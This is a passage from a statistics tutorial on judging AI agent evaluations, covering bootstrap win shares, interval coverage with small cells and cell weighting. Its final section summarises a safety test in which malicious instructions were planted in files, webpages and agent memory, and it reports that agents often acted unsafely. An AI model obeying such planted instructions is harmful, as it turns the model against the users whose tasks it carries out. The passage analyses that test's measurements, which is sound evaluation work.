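If A and B have the same long-run success rate, one of them will still usually score higher in a given evaluation, and the bootstrap will give that agent a win share above 50 percent. To judge whether a win share of 72 percent is impressive, an evaluator needs to know what shares equally good agents typically produce.

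Let *z* be A's observed lead divided by its standard error. If the agents are equal and the evaluation is large enough for a normal approximation, *z* follows a standard normal distribution. The bootstrap centres its differences on the observed lead, so A's win share is Φ(*z*), the fraction of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. For any *u* between 0 and 1, Φ(*z*) is below *u* exactly when *z* is below the distribution's *u*-quantile, which happens with probability *u*. A's win share is therefore uniformly distributed, and is as likely to fall between 90 and 100 percent as between 45 and 55 percent.

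An evaluator usually looks at the leading agent's share. If A's share is *U*, the leader's share is the larger of *U* and 1 − *U*, which is uniform between 50 and 100 percent and averages 75 percent. The table shows how often equal agents produce a leader with at least a given share, counting each tie as half a win.

| Leader's win share | Lead in standard errors | How often equal agents produce a share this high |
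|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.25 | 80% |
| 75% | 0.67 | 50% |
| 90% | 1.28 | 20% |
| 95% | 1.64 | 10% |
| 97.5% | 1.96 | 5% |
| 99% | 2.33 | 2% |

A's share of 72 percent, or 77 percent with ties split, is unremarkable. If the two agents were equally good, one would still lead by at least two conversations out of 20 in about 57 percent of evaluations.

A modest win share isn't evidence that the agents are equal. If A's true lead were 10 points and the standard error 13, its win share would average about 71 percent over repeated evaluations, and in the middle 80 percent of them it would range from 30 to 98 percent. The win share varies between evaluations because it depends on the same few conversations as the ranking.

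The 75 percent average assumes that the bootstrap estimates the standard error correctly. With small cells the estimate is usually too low, for reasons the next section explains, and this raises the leader's average share when the agents are equal. With five conversations per cell, the average is about 77 percent.

The same caution applies whenever researchers calculate a share only for results they have already observed. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares how well language models' confidence matches their accuracy. In 265 of 720 comparisons, adjusting the raw scores for differences in accuracy reversed which model did better. The researchers then drew 2,000 resamples for each comparison and calculated how often each reversal remained, which they called its retention probability. The median across the reversals was 91.9 percent.

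A reversal occurs when the raw and adjusted differences have opposite signs. If the raw difference were firmly established and the adjusted one were truly zero, an observed reversal would still have an average retention probability of 75 percent. The median retention probability is well above that, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the reversals, but only 122 of the 265 reversals remained in at least 95 percent of resamples. On one of the two calibration measures, 86 of 120 settings had a reversal, but only 31 did under a stricter count that required one difference's interval to lie entirely above zero and the other's entirely below.

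### When a win share can be read as a probability

Reading a win share of 72 percent as a 72 percent probability that A has the higher true success rate requires a further assumption. *Standardizing Longitudinal Radiology Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (2026) calls the corresponding figure the "empirical probability" that one model outperformed another, which is accurate as a description of the resamples.

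A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each possible difference was before the evaluation. The analyst then updates the prior with the data to get a posterior distribution, which gives the probability that A is better. The bootstrap doesn't require a prior, but under certain conditions it gives nearly the same probability as a Bayesian analysis with a particular prior.

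Efron and Tibshirani (1998) showed in *The Problem of Regions* why a bootstrap share can approximate a posterior probability. Suppose the observed difference is normally distributed around the true one with a known standard error, and the prior is flat, meaning that every true difference is equally plausible in advance. The posterior is then a normal distribution centred on the observed difference with the same standard error, and the bootstrap differences have this distribution too. For A and B, the posterior probability that A is better is about 78 percent, and the win share with ties split is 77 percent.

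The Bayesian reading has a serious defence. Success rates averaged over many conversations are roughly normal, a flat prior favours neither agent, and p-values agree with the posterior in this setting. *Demystify Lindley's Paradox by Interpreting P-value as Posterior Probability* (2020) gives a worked example that tests whether a success rate exceeds one half. The one-sided p-value and the posterior probability that the rate does not exceed one half are both 0.0179.

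The agreement also depends on the shape of the boundary between the values that make a claim true and those that make it false. Efron and Tibshirani considered a measurement 7 units from the origin in four-dimensional space and asked whether the true point was more than 5 units from the origin. The claim held in 98.8 percent of bootstrap samples, but one minus the p-value was only 96.0 percent. The two figures differ because the boundary, 5 units from the origin, is curved. For two agents, the boundary is the straight line on which their averages are equal, so the problem doesn't arise. It can arise for claims about which of three or more agents ranks first.

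The flat prior is harder to defend for most agent comparisons. It treats a true lead of 40 to 45 points as just as plausible as one of 0 to 5 points, but developers often compare variants that differ by a few lines in a prompt. Suppose such changes have typically shifted the success rate by about 5 points in either direction. With a normal prior centred on zero and a standard deviation of 5 points, the probability that A is better falls from 78 to 61 percent. If there were independent reasons to expect A to be better, such as a much stronger model, the probability would be higher than 78 percent.

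The prior also explains how a 77 percent share can be typical of equal agents and still be a reasonable posterior probability. Across many comparisons with large and varied true differences, an agent with a 77 percent share would be the better one about 77 percent of the time. If a team mostly tests near-identical variants, many of the 77 percent shares would come from pairs with almost no difference, and the leader would be the better agent less often.

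*Gene set bagging for estimating replicability of gene set analyses* (2013) takes a similar position on bootstrap shares in genetics. It treats them as a first approximation to a posterior probability under a prior that adds little information, and warns against reading them as a measure of statistical significance. An evaluator who makes a probability statement about A and B should therefore name the prior.

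### A better average and a better next conversation

The win share also differs from the chance that A will do better than B in the next conversation. If A and B each have one more conversation in a randomly chosen scenario, and the observed rates are the true ones, only A succeeds 23 percent of the time, only B succeeds 13 percent of the time, and both succeed or both fail the remaining 64 percent of the time.

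With 2,000 conversations per agent and the same success rates, the standard error would fall from 13 points to 1.3, and A's win share would be practically 100 percent. But the chance that A's next conversation goes better than B's would still be 23 percent. An agent can therefore have a high win share even when few users would notice the difference.

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates how often one machine learning method beats another in a single training run. It compares runs from the two methods in pairs, counts how often one method wins, and computes an interval for that rate with a percentile bootstrap of the pairs. An evaluator can do the same with conversations, but should state that the result compares single conversations, because "the probability that A beats B" can also refer to a different quantity.

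### Why overlapping intervals prove little

Some evaluations calculate a separate interval for each agent and leave readers to check whether the intervals overlap. If they don't, the agents' averages almost certainly differ. But the averages may differ even when the intervals overlap, because the interval for a difference is narrower than the two separate intervals suggest.

If two independent averages have the same standard error *s*, their separate 95 percent intervals overlap until the averages are 2 × 1.96*s* = 3.92*s* apart. The standard error of the difference is √2 × *s*, so the interval for the difference excludes zero once the gap exceeds 1.96 × √2 × *s* = 2.77*s*. For gaps between 2.77*s* and 3.92*s*, the separate intervals overlap even though the interval for the difference excludes zero. Pairing lowers the 2.77*s* threshold when both agents tend to do worse on the same scenarios.

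*UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), a toolkit for testing language models in multi-turn conversations, resampled whole dialogues 1,000 times and reported a separate 95 percent interval for each model on seven benchmarks. On LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 69.05 percent (interval 67.82 to 70.21) and Qwen-3.6-27B scored 66.80 percent (interval 65.54 to 68.04). The intervals overlap slightly, so a reader might conclude that the models are indistinguishable.

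The interval widths imply standard errors of about 0.61 and 0.64 points. If the two models' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.61² + 0.64²) = 0.88. The interval for the 2.25-point difference then runs from about 0.5 to 4.0 points, and Gemini-3.1-Pro's win share is over 99 percent. Both models faced the same dialogues, so a paired bootstrap would probably give a narrower interval.

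The developers concluded that the model rankings were stable because the intervals were mostly narrow, but some positions are not stable. GLM-5 came first on LoCoMo with 69.26 percent, 0.21 points ahead of Gemini-3.1-Pro. The same calculation gives GLM-5 a win share of about 60 percent, which is less than the leading model would get on average if the two were equally good. On PersonaMem, a test of personalisation, Gemini-3.1-Pro and Gemma-4-31B tied at 79.29 percent.

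A reported interval may also not belong to the score beside it. On the safety benchmark SafeDialBench, Qwen3-Max scored 62.98 percent, but its interval runs from 60.26 to 62.46. A percentile interval for an average normally contains the observed average. The team reduced this benchmark from 4,053 dialogues to 1,036 to save money, so the interval probably comes from the full set and the score from the smaller one. Qwen3-Max had scored 61.33 percent on the full set, which is close to the middle of the interval. The interval is also about half as wide as those of several other models, as expected with four times as many dialogues. Comparing it with an interval from the smaller set would mix results from two different tests.

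Directly resampling the difference avoids these problems. The analyst calculates both averages within the same resample, so the difference reflects any correlation between the agents.

### How many resamples are enough

Resamples are random, so two analysts with the same data get slightly different win shares. This variation is called Monte Carlo error. For a share *p* from *R* independent resamples, its standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*R*). With a share of 72 percent and 10,000 resamples, the standard error is 0.45 percentage points, so one analyst might report 71.6 percent and another 72.3. With 1,000 resamples, it rises to 1.4 points. The ends of the interval are less stable than its centre, because only 25 of 1,000 resamples lie below the 2.5th percentile.

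Ten thousand resamples are enough for most purposes and take seconds on a modern computer. A million would reduce the Monte Carlo error to 0.04 points but leave the standard error of A's lead at 13 points. Fixing the random seed lets others reproduce the exact figure but doesn't make it more accurate.

The share of resamples in which a model comes first can be estimated precisely and still depend heavily on a single task. *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026) compared several language model designs on a suite of tasks and resampled the tasks 10,000 times, using the same draw for every model. The TGTree design came first in 52.18 percent of resamples and Pause-2 in 42.27 percent, with a Monte Carlo error of about half a point. Without one task, the yes-or-no question set BoolQ, TGTree's share fell to 27.00 percent and Pause-2's rose to 67.30 percent. More resamples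 would have made both sets of shares more precise without settling which design is better.

A win share of 100 percent means only that no resample ended in a tie or a loss. In their study of customer service agents, Zhang, Xu and Chen drew 5,000 resamples per comparison, and some p-values came out as zero because one tail contained no resamples. They print these values as 0* and explain that the asterisk means the number of resamples was finite, not that the probability is known to be zero. If losses made up 0.06 percent of all possible resamples, 5,000 draws would still miss them about 5 percent of the time. A common remedy is to add one to both the number of resamples in the tail and the total, which gives 1/5,001, or about 0.0002, instead of zero.

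If no resample has shown a loss, drawing more can produce one only if the data allow it. In the paired redraw of whole scenarios, for example, B would still have no wins after a million resamples. Similarly, one model in the customer service study, minimax-text, had no successes in its 27 matched pairs of runs, either with the plans or with the shuffled words, so every resample was a tie and the interval for the difference ran from zero to zero. This is not evidence that the plans have exactly no effect on the model. Comparisons of rare risk events have the same problem.

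## Judging intervals when each cell holds few conversations

A 95% percentile bootstrap interval contains the true value about 95% of the time only in large samples. With five conversations per cell, or four scenarios, the interval is usually too narrow and sometimes has zero width. These problems have several causes, which need different fixes.

### A standard error that is too small

The five scores used to introduce the bootstrap were 6, 8, 4, 7 and 5, with a mean of 6. Their squared distances from the mean add up to 10. The bootstrap treats the five scores as the whole population, so it divides 10 by 5 to get a variance of 2. This is too low on average, because the scores in a sample tend to be closer to their own mean than to the true mean. The usual correction divides by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, which gives 2.5.

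The bootstrap variance is therefore (*n* − 1)/*n* times what it should be, and the standard error is off by the square root of that factor. For the five scores, the bootstrap standard error is 0.63 instead of 0.71, a shortfall of about 11 percent. With three scores the shortfall is 18 percent, and with 20 it is under 3 percent.

The bootstrap within fixed scenarios redraws each cell separately, so *n* is the 5 conversations in each cell, not the 20 that each agent has in total. The standard error of A's lead over B should be 14.6 percentage points, not 13.0, and the interval widens from between −15 and +35 points to between −19 and +39. With five conversations per cell, the standard error would still be 11 percent too small even with hundreds of scenarios, and a nominal 95 percent interval would contain the true value about 92 percent of the time.

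The analyst can easily correct the standard error by multiplying it by √(*n*/(*n* − 1)), or by drawing *n* − 1 conversations from each cell instead of *n*, which makes the resampled means more variable by the right amount. Neither correction works with one conversation per cell, because every draw from such a cell returns the same conversation.

### A standard error that is itself uncertain

A variance calculated from five scores can be far from the true one even after the correction. The t distribution allows for this with a larger multiplier than the normal distribution's 1.96. For a mean of five scores it is 2.78, which gives an interval from 4.0 to 8.0 in the example, compared with 4.8 to 7.2 from the percentile bootstrap.

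The table shows the combined effect of the two problems. The first column gives the number of resampling units, such as whole scenarios or the conversations in a single cell. The coverage figures are approximate and assume normally distributed scores.

| Independent units | Shortfall in the standard error | t multiplier | Coverage of a "95 percent" percentile interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18% | 4.30 | 75% |
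| 4 | 13% | 3.18 | 81% |
| 5 | 11% | 2.78 | 85% |
| 8 | 6% | 2.36 | 89% |
| 12 | 4% | 2.20 | 91% |
| 15 | 3% | 2.14 | 92% |
| 30 | 2% | 2.05 | 94% |

A simulation based on a real agent evaluation gives nearly the same figures. In *DMAIC-Bench*, Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents stop an industrial data analysis when a preliminary check fails. They resampled whole cases because their 97 tasks came from 15 cases, and tasks from the same case resemble each other. To check their intervals, they simulated evaluations with case sizes and success rates like those they had observed. The 95 percent percentile interval contained the true rate 91 percent of the time with 12 cases and 92 percent with 15. A t interval, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of cases minus one, contained it 93 to 95 percent of the time.

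The difference hardly affected their conclusions. Expert reviewers estimated that agents acted on invalid evidence in their reports at 47 percent of the decisions where the analysis should have stopped or changed course. The percentile interval for that rate runs from 31 to 61 percent, and the t interval from 30 to 64. With 12 or 15 units, then, a percentile interval is slightly too narrow, but the choice of method matters much more with four units, where its coverage is closer to 81 percent.

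### Fewer resamples than the computer draws

A cell of five conversations has at most 126 distinct resamples, even if 10,000 are drawn, because the order of the draws doesn't affect the mean. For *n* conversations the number is (2*n* − 1)!/(*n*!(*n* − 1)!), which is 10 when *n* is 3.

With three conversations in a cell, the 95 percent percentile interval always runs from the lowest observed score to the highest. All three draws in a resample land on the lowest score in 1 of 27 cases, or 3.7 percent, which is more than the 2.5 percent that the interval cuts off at each end. The same applies to the highest score. The interval misses the true mean whenever all three scores fall on the same side of it, which happens a quarter of the time if the scores are symmetrically distributed. SIM-VAIL, the mental health evaluation, has three conversations per cell, so a percentile interval for one chatbot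 and one user profile would just be the range of the three scores.

When there are few runs, the width of a bootstrap interval depends heavily on luck. A narrow interval from three runs may only mean that the three happened to agree. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a study of how much language models' reasoning results vary between runs, tracked interval width as the number of runs grew from 3 to 30. The median width shrank sharply over roughly the first ten runs and was below two percentage points by 30, but at three runs a few settings had intervals more than 30 points wide.

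Pass-or-fail scoring makes the resamples even coarser, because five conversations can produce only six success rates. If four of the five succeed, the percentile interval runs from 40 to 100 percent.

### Failures that the sample missed

Agent A succeeded in all five conversations in scenario 2, so every resample of that cell has a success rate of 100 percent and the bootstrap interval has zero width. But an agent with a true success rate of 90 percent would also succeed in all five conversations 59 percent of the time. The Wilson interval, explained below, puts the range of true rates compatible with this result at 57 to 100 percent.

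The zero width carries over into comparisons. B succeeded in four of five conversations in scenario 2, and the bootstrap interval for A's lead there runs from 0 to +60 points. B never wins a resample, because A's resampled rate is always 100 percent. In the full comparison, the cell adds nothing to the standard error of A's average, so an agent with several perfect cells will appear to have an unusually precise score. (Risk events raise the same problem at the other end of the scale, when an agent has none in any conversation.)

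### Wilson and Beta intervals for pass-or-fail marks

The textbook interval for a success rate *p̂* is *p̂* ± 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*). It also has zero width when every conversation succeeds, because it calculates the standard error from the observed rate. The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error separately for each possible true rate *θ*. It includes every *θ* that satisfies

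|*p̂* − *θ*| ≤ *z* × √(*θ*(1 − *θ*)/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. For five successes in five, *p̂* is 1 and the condition simplifies to *θ* ≥ *n*/(*n* + *z*²) = 5/8.84, or 57 percent. The general solution is

(*np̂* + *z*²/2)/(*n* + *z*²) ± *z*/(*n* + *z*²) × √(*np̂*(1 − *p̂*) + *z*²/4).

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, explains the first term intuitively. Since *z*² is about 4, the centre of the interval is the success rate after adding roughly two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures. In a small sample, this pulls the centre noticeably towards 50 percent.

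Wilson's coverage is close to 95 percent on average but not at every true rate. With five conversations and a true rate just above 96 percent, it falls to about 83 percent, because a single failure puts the whole interval below the true rate. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities, never falls below its stated coverage, but it is usually wider than necessary. For A's second cell, it runs from 48 to 100 percent.

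A Bayesian alternative starts with a prior that treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After *S* successes and *F* failures, the posterior is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + *S* and 1 + *F*, and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. For five successes in five conversations, the interval is 54 to 99.6 percent.

The hybrid score interval for the difference between two agents in one scenario combines their Wilson intervals. Each limit is calculated from the distances between the agents' observed rates and the relevant ends of their Wilson intervals, combined as the square root of the sum of their squares. For A's lead in scenario 2, the interval is −26 to +62 points. Unlike the bootstrap interval of 0 to +60, it includes values where B is better.

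### How the methods performed in simulated evaluations

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared these methods on simulated data with known success rates. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the textbook interval in large samples. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes, *N* = 3, 10, 30 and 100, or 80,000 in all. They then counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate, using 10,000 resamples for each bootstrap.

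The textbook and bootstrap intervals fell well short of their stated coverage in small samples. Even with 100 observations, the textbook 95 percent interval contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time. The Wilson and Beta intervals came close to the stated level at all four sample sizes and were narrower than the other intervals for any given coverage.

The smallest size, three runs, shows why the bootstrap does so badly. If the true rate is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, three runs are equally likely to produce 0, 1, 2 or 3 successes. The percentile interval has zero width and misses the true rate when there are 0 or 3 successes, but spans 0 to 100 percent and always contains the true rate when there are 1 or 2. Coverage is therefore exactly 50 percent, and none of the intervals is useful. With five runs, a third of the intervals have zero width, so coverage can't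 exceed 67 percent.

The Beta interval had an advantage in this test because its prior matched the distribution of the true rates, which guarantees correct coverage on average. To address this, Bowyer and colleagues also drew the true rates from other distributions, including some concentrated at high or low values. With little data, the mismatch made the Beta intervals too wide, which is a safer error than making them too narrow, and the effect shrank quickly as the samples grew. The Wilson interval uses no prior, so its good average coverage is the stronger result.

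Their other simulations favour Bayesian methods more clearly. When they grouped questions into related tasks, only intervals from a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every size. Bayesian intervals also did best at comparing two AI models on the same questions. But here too, the main tests analysed data with the same kind of statistical model that had generated it, and real scenarios may differ in ways that model leaves out.

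For A and B, the choice of prior already makes a visible difference. A uniform prior acts like two additional conversations, one success and one failure. Giving each of the eight cells its own uniform prior shrinks A's estimated lead from 10 points to 7 and puts the probability that A is better at 73 percent. A single uniform prior for each agent, which ignores the scenarios, gives a lead of 9 points and a probability of 76 percent. Neither choice makes the evidence for A strong. (Some models let cells share information through partial pooling, so that the data determine how far each estimate moves.)

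### A t interval on scenario differences

For a claim about other scenarios, the simplest calculation uses one number per scenario, A's success rate minus B's. The four differences are 0, 20, 0 and 20 points. Their mean is 10, their standard deviation (dividing by *n* − 1) is 11.5, and the standard error is 11.5/√4 = 5.8. Multiplying the standard error by 3.18, the t multiplier for four scenarios, gives a margin of 18 points, so the 95% interval runs from −8 to +28 points.

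This method keeps the pairing between agents, handles any dependence among conversations in the same scenario, works for graded scores and takes one line of code. The simulation by Peng and colleagues supports using the t interval with 12 to 15 units. With four units, its coverage depends on the differences being roughly normal, and four are too few to check that.

The t interval also doesn't remove the accidental agreement described earlier, so it is narrower than the corrected interval for the four fixed scenarios, which runs from −19 to +39 points. If B had succeeded in its one failed conversation in scenario 1, the t interval would run from −25 to +35 points. When the scenario-level interval is narrower than the corrected one, the corrected one is safer to report, though it still leaves out any real variation between scenarios.

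Bowyer and colleagues reject t intervals for comparing two success rates in very small samples. They found that t intervals had better coverage than the textbook interval but could be more than 100 points wide. This objection is fair for single cells with pass-or-fail marks, where the hybrid score or Beta approach is better. It is weaker for averages over scenarios, because each difference already combines several conversations. The interval for A's lead is 36 points wide, which is imprecise but still informative.

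The Wilson interval can also account for scenarios if the analyst adjusts the effective sample size and the degrees of freedom. Anglin simulated texts grouped by author and found that formula-based intervals were accurate only after both adjustments. For A's 16 successes in 20, the ordinary Wilson interval runs from 58 to 92 percent. If the correlation within scenarios were 0.3, the effective sample size would be about nine, and the interval would run from 48 to 95 percent. Replacing 1.96 with the t multiplier for four scenarios widens it further, to between 31 and 97 percent.

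### Improved versions of the bootstrap

The bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap, or BCa, uses the same resamples as the percentile interval but takes its endpoints from different percentiles. It chooses them based on the share of resampled estimates that fall below the observed estimate and on how skewed the data are, which the analyst estimates by leaving out one observation at a time. If a few disastrous conversations pull down an otherwise high average, BCa moves both ends of the interval to allow for the skew.

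*Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026) tested BCa on 1,000 simulated data sets with moderately skewed scores. With 50 observations, the 95 percent BCa interval covered the true mean 94.3 percent of the time, compared with 91.2 percent for the percentile interval. With 1,000 observations, coverage for both was within half a point of 95 percent. The paper also reports 88.7 percent coverage for the t interval at 50 observations, which looks too low. Skewness of this size should lower the t interval's coverage by only one or two points, so the reported figure is weak evidence against using t intervals.

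The studentized bootstrap replaces the multipliers from the t table with ones estimated from the data. For each resample, it subtracts the original mean from the resampled mean and divides by the resample's own standard error. Percentiles of these ratios become the new multipliers. This method can work well for graded scores in moderate samples because it adapts to skewness.

Neither BCa nor the studentized bootstrap solves the problem of small cells. BCa takes its endpoints from the resampled values, so if all of them are 100 percent, the interval still has zero width. The studentized bootstrap can fail even when a cell contains both outcomes, because it divides by each resample's standard error. With four successes in five conversations, about 33 percent of resamples contain only successes, so their standard error is zero.

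### What a test without distributional assumptions can detect

A permutation test measures how often randomly relabelling the conversations by agent produces a lead at least as large as the observed one. If two agents are equally good in a scenario, any conversation could as easily have come from either. The test makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed, but the number of possible relabellings limits how small its p-value can be.

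Suppose A and B have three runs each, and all of A's scores are higher than all of B's. Six runs can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways. The observed division is the most extreme in A's favour, and swapping the groups gives an equally extreme result in B's favour. The smallest possible two-sided p-value from a permutation test is therefore 2/20 = 0.10, so three runs each can't reach the conventional 0.05 level, however large the gap. With four runs each there are 70 divisions, and the minimum falls to 0.03.

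The sign-flip test on scenario differences has a similar limit. Four scenarios allow only 16 sign patterns, so the two-sided p-value can't be smaller than 2/16 = 0.125, even if A wins all four. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six scenarios. The actual differences give a two-sided p-value of 0.50.

A t test can give much smaller p-values from the same data. If A's three scores were 8.0, 8.1 and 8.2 and B's were 6.0, 6.1 and 6.2, the t test would give a p-value of about 0.00002. It is smaller only because the t test assumes that scores are normally distributed. Under that assumption, the tiny spread within each group rules out occasional outliers, but three runs are too few to show whether an agent has them.

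If a claim concerns only these four scenarios, the analyst can permute the agent labels within each one. Ten conversations can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways, so four scenarios allow about four billion relabellings, enough that their number no longer limits how small the p-value can be in practice. For A and B, the p-value is 0.36 one-sided and 0.72 two-sided. The one-sided value is even weaker evidence for A than the bootstrap's 0.28.

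When each agent has only one pass-or-fail run per scenario, the exact McNemar test applies. It discards scenarios in which both agents succeeded or both failed and tests whether the rest divide evenly between the two agents. This is another form of the sign-flip test, so it also needs at least six remaining scenarios, all favouring the same agent, to reach significance at the 0.05 level.

### When the bootstrap is still worth using

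In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulates many small evaluations and advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 test items. His software package, *evalstats*, reports no statistics below 15 items. The warning about the bootstrap fits the evidence above, but the lower cutoff, which Arawjo describes as only loosely based on his simulations, is less helpful. Someone who saw five successes in five conversations would have only the figure "100 percent", whereas a Wilson interval of 57 to 100 percent would also show how uncertain that figure is.

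The best argument for the bootstrap is that it works for scores with no convenient interval formula, because it recomputes the score on each resample. The Wilson formula doesn't apply to the F1 score, for example, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that a system flags. The overall reward in *DMAIC-Bench* is even more complicated. It is the harmonic mean of four measures, multiplied by a penalty for misusing statistical methods, and it is set to zero if the agent used data it should not have accessed.

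This flexibility doesn't guarantee good coverage. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for F1 were also too narrow, while a Bayesian model of the four underlying counts (true and false positives, true and false negatives) had nearly the right coverage. Such a model is preferable in small samples when one is available, but building one may be impractical for a reward with many interacting parts.

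Anglin proposes repairing the bootstrap by adding imaginary observations before resampling. For a success rate, the analyst adds one success and one failure, then draws resamples of the enlarged size. A's second cell becomes six successes in seven, and the percentile interval runs from 57 to 100 percent, matching the Wilson interval to the nearest percentage point. For F1, the analyst adds one imaginary case to each of the four counts. In Anglin's simulations this was more accurate than the ordinary percentile bootstrap, which was among the least accurate methods.

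Anglin also compared the two-stage bootstrap with one that redraws only whole groups. The two-stage version was more accurate when each group held a moderate number of observations but too conservative when each held only a few, so with five conversations per cell its intervals will probably be somewhat too wide.

The table matches common situations to a method. Where the running example provides the data, the last column gives the result.

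| Data and claim | Method | Result or main limit |
|---|---|---|
| One agent in one scenario, pass or fail | Wilson or Beta interval | A in scenario 2: 57% to 100% (Wilson) |
| Two agents in one scenario, pass or fail | Hybrid score interval or two Beta posteriors | A's lead in scenario 2: −26 to +62 points (hybrid score) |
| One agent in one scenario, graded scores | t interval | Very wide with three conversations |
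| Two agents, several runs per cell, only these scenarios | Bootstrap within cells with the √(*n*/(*n* − 1)) correction, or permutation within scenarios | A's lead: −19 to +39 points; two-sided p = 0.72 |
| Two agents, fewer than six scenarios, claim about others | t interval on scenario differences, checked against the fixed-scenario interval | A's lead: −8 to +28 points, which is probably too narrow |
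| Two agents, six to about 30 scenarios, claim about others | t interval on scenario differences, with a sign-flip test | Assumes the scenarios are independent |
| Two agents, one pass-or-fail run per cell | Exact McNemar test | Needs at least six scenarios with different outcomes |
| Two agents, dozens of scenarios or more, graded scores | Paired bootstrap of scenarios, with BCa if the scores are skewed | Rare failures may still be missing from the data |
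| A score with no formula | Bayesian model of the counts if practical, otherwise a bootstrap with imaginary observations | Coverage is uncertain in small samples |

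## Averaging over unequal and noisy cells

In the running example, every agent has five conversations in every scenario, so averaging over conversations gives the same result as averaging over scenarios. Many evaluations have unequal cells because runs crash, the money runs out, or the data come from live use, where customers decide which problems come up. The ranking can then depend on how the evaluator weights the cells.

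### What a grouped mean assumes

A grouped mean is the average score over all conversations that share a label, such as an agent's name. If *pₛ* is the agent's success rate in scenario *s*, the mean is the sum of *wₛ* × *pₛ* over all scenarios, with weights *wₛ* that add up to 1. Averaging over conversations weights each scenario by *nₛ*/*N*, its share of the agent's conversations. Averaging over scenarios weights each of the *S* scenarios by 1/*S*. An evaluator can also base the weights on expected use, for instance 70 percent for a problem that 70 percent of customers bring.

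Ranking agents by the mean also assumes that differences between cells don't matter to the decision. An agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time in each of the four scenarios has the same mean as one that always succeeds in three and succeeds 20 percent of the time in the fourth. If customers report a stolen card in the fourth scenario, few developers would consider the two agents equally good.

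Applying the same weights to agents A, B and C leaves A first and C last whatever the weights are, because A does at least as well as B in every scenario, and B at least as well as C. The weights do change the size of A's lead over B. A is ahead of B only in scenarios 2 and 4, and if these made up a tenth of real use, its lead would shrink from 10 points to 2.

### When the better agent has the lower average

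Two more invented agents, D and E, each have 40 conversations, but most of D's are in hard scenarios and most of E's are in easy ones.

| Agent | Easy scenarios | Hard scenarios | All conversations | Equal weight for easy and hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 9 of 10 (90%) | 12 of 30 (40%) | 21 of 40 (52.5%) | 65% |
| E | 24 of 30 (80%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 27 of 40 (67.5%) | 55% |

D is 10 points better than E in both groups but 15 points worse overall, an example of Simpson's paradox. This happens because averaging over conversations weights easy and hard scenarios differently for each agent. Easy scenarios make up 25 percent of D's average and 75 percent of E's, and both agents do 50 points better on easy scenarios than on hard ones. The difference in mix therefore lowers D's average relative to E's by 0.5 × 50 = 25 points, which is more than D's 10-point advantage.

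Live data can easily produce this pattern. If a company sends its difficult customers to the agent it trusts most, that agent may end up with the lowest average.

D leads by 10 points under any weights that both agents share. The reversal can't happen when each scenario has the same number of conversations for every agent, even if some scenarios have more than others. Averaging over conversations is then reasonable, provided the counts reflect how often each problem occurs in use.

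Equal weights give a cell of ten conversations as much influence as one of 30, so noise in the small cell has more effect on the average. E's standard error is 8.1 points with equal weights, compared with 6.6 points when averaging over conversations. The smaller standard error is not an advantage here, because E's average over conversations can't be compared with D's.

### A stable answer to the wrong question

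The bootstrap doesn't detect the reversal. If the computer draws 40 conversations from each agent's whole pool and compares the pooled means, E's win share is about 92 percent, counting ties as half. Drawing within cells raises the share to 94 percent, because every resample then has the same unequal mix.

With equal weights for easy and hard scenarios, the same draws within cells give D a win share of about 83 percent. Both calculations resample correctly but estimate different quantities, and only the one with shared weights compares the agents on the same mix of scenarios.

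More data would sharpen the conflict. With ten times as many conversations and the same proportions, E would win nearly every resample under the pooled mean, and D would win 99.9 percent under equal weights.

The remedy is to choose the weights before resampling, then calculate each scenario's mean in every resample and combine those means using the weights. Drawing runs within each cell also ensures that no cell is empty.

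### Weights in two real data sets

In *AGENTS4D*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) checked how much the weights mattered in a safety test. They turned 76 office tasks into 328 cases, each with a malicious instruction planted in a place such as a file, a webpage or the agent's memory. They paired five language models with four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools) and ran each of the 20 pairings once on every case, for 6,560 runs. The main measure was the conditional unsafe rate, which leaves out inconclusive runs and safe runs with no evidence that the agent encountered the planted instruction or defended against it.

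This rate was 75.75 percent when every case counted equally. Some tasks had more cases than others, and when Zhou and colleagues gave each task the same total weight, the rate fell to 71.99 percent and the task completion rate fell from 93.73 to 92.39 percent. Agents were often unsafe and usually finished the task under either weighting.

Redrawing whole tasks gives a 95 percent bootstrap interval of 72.08 to 79.51 percent for the case-weighted rate. The task-weighted rate lies just below this interval. The interval accounts for chance in which tasks the test contained, but not for the possibility that a reader would have preferred different weights.

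Every pairing faced the same 328 cases, but rankings can still reverse, as they did between D and E, because the conditional rate leaves out runs in which the agent never opened the dangerous file, and the number of such runs differs between agents. Over all 328 runs, the harness OpenClaw with the model MiniMax-M3 was unsafe in 191 (58.2 percent), and Codex with Qwen3.7-Plus in 168 (51.2 percent). The conditional rate keeps 311 runs for OpenClaw and 263 for Codex, which raises OpenClaw's unsafe rate to 61.4 percent and Codex's to 63.9 percent, reversing their order. Leaving out those runs is reasonable if the question is how well agents resist an attack they have seen. For a developer who wants to know how often harm occurs, the full 328 runs are the better denominator, because avoiding the file is part of the agent's performance.

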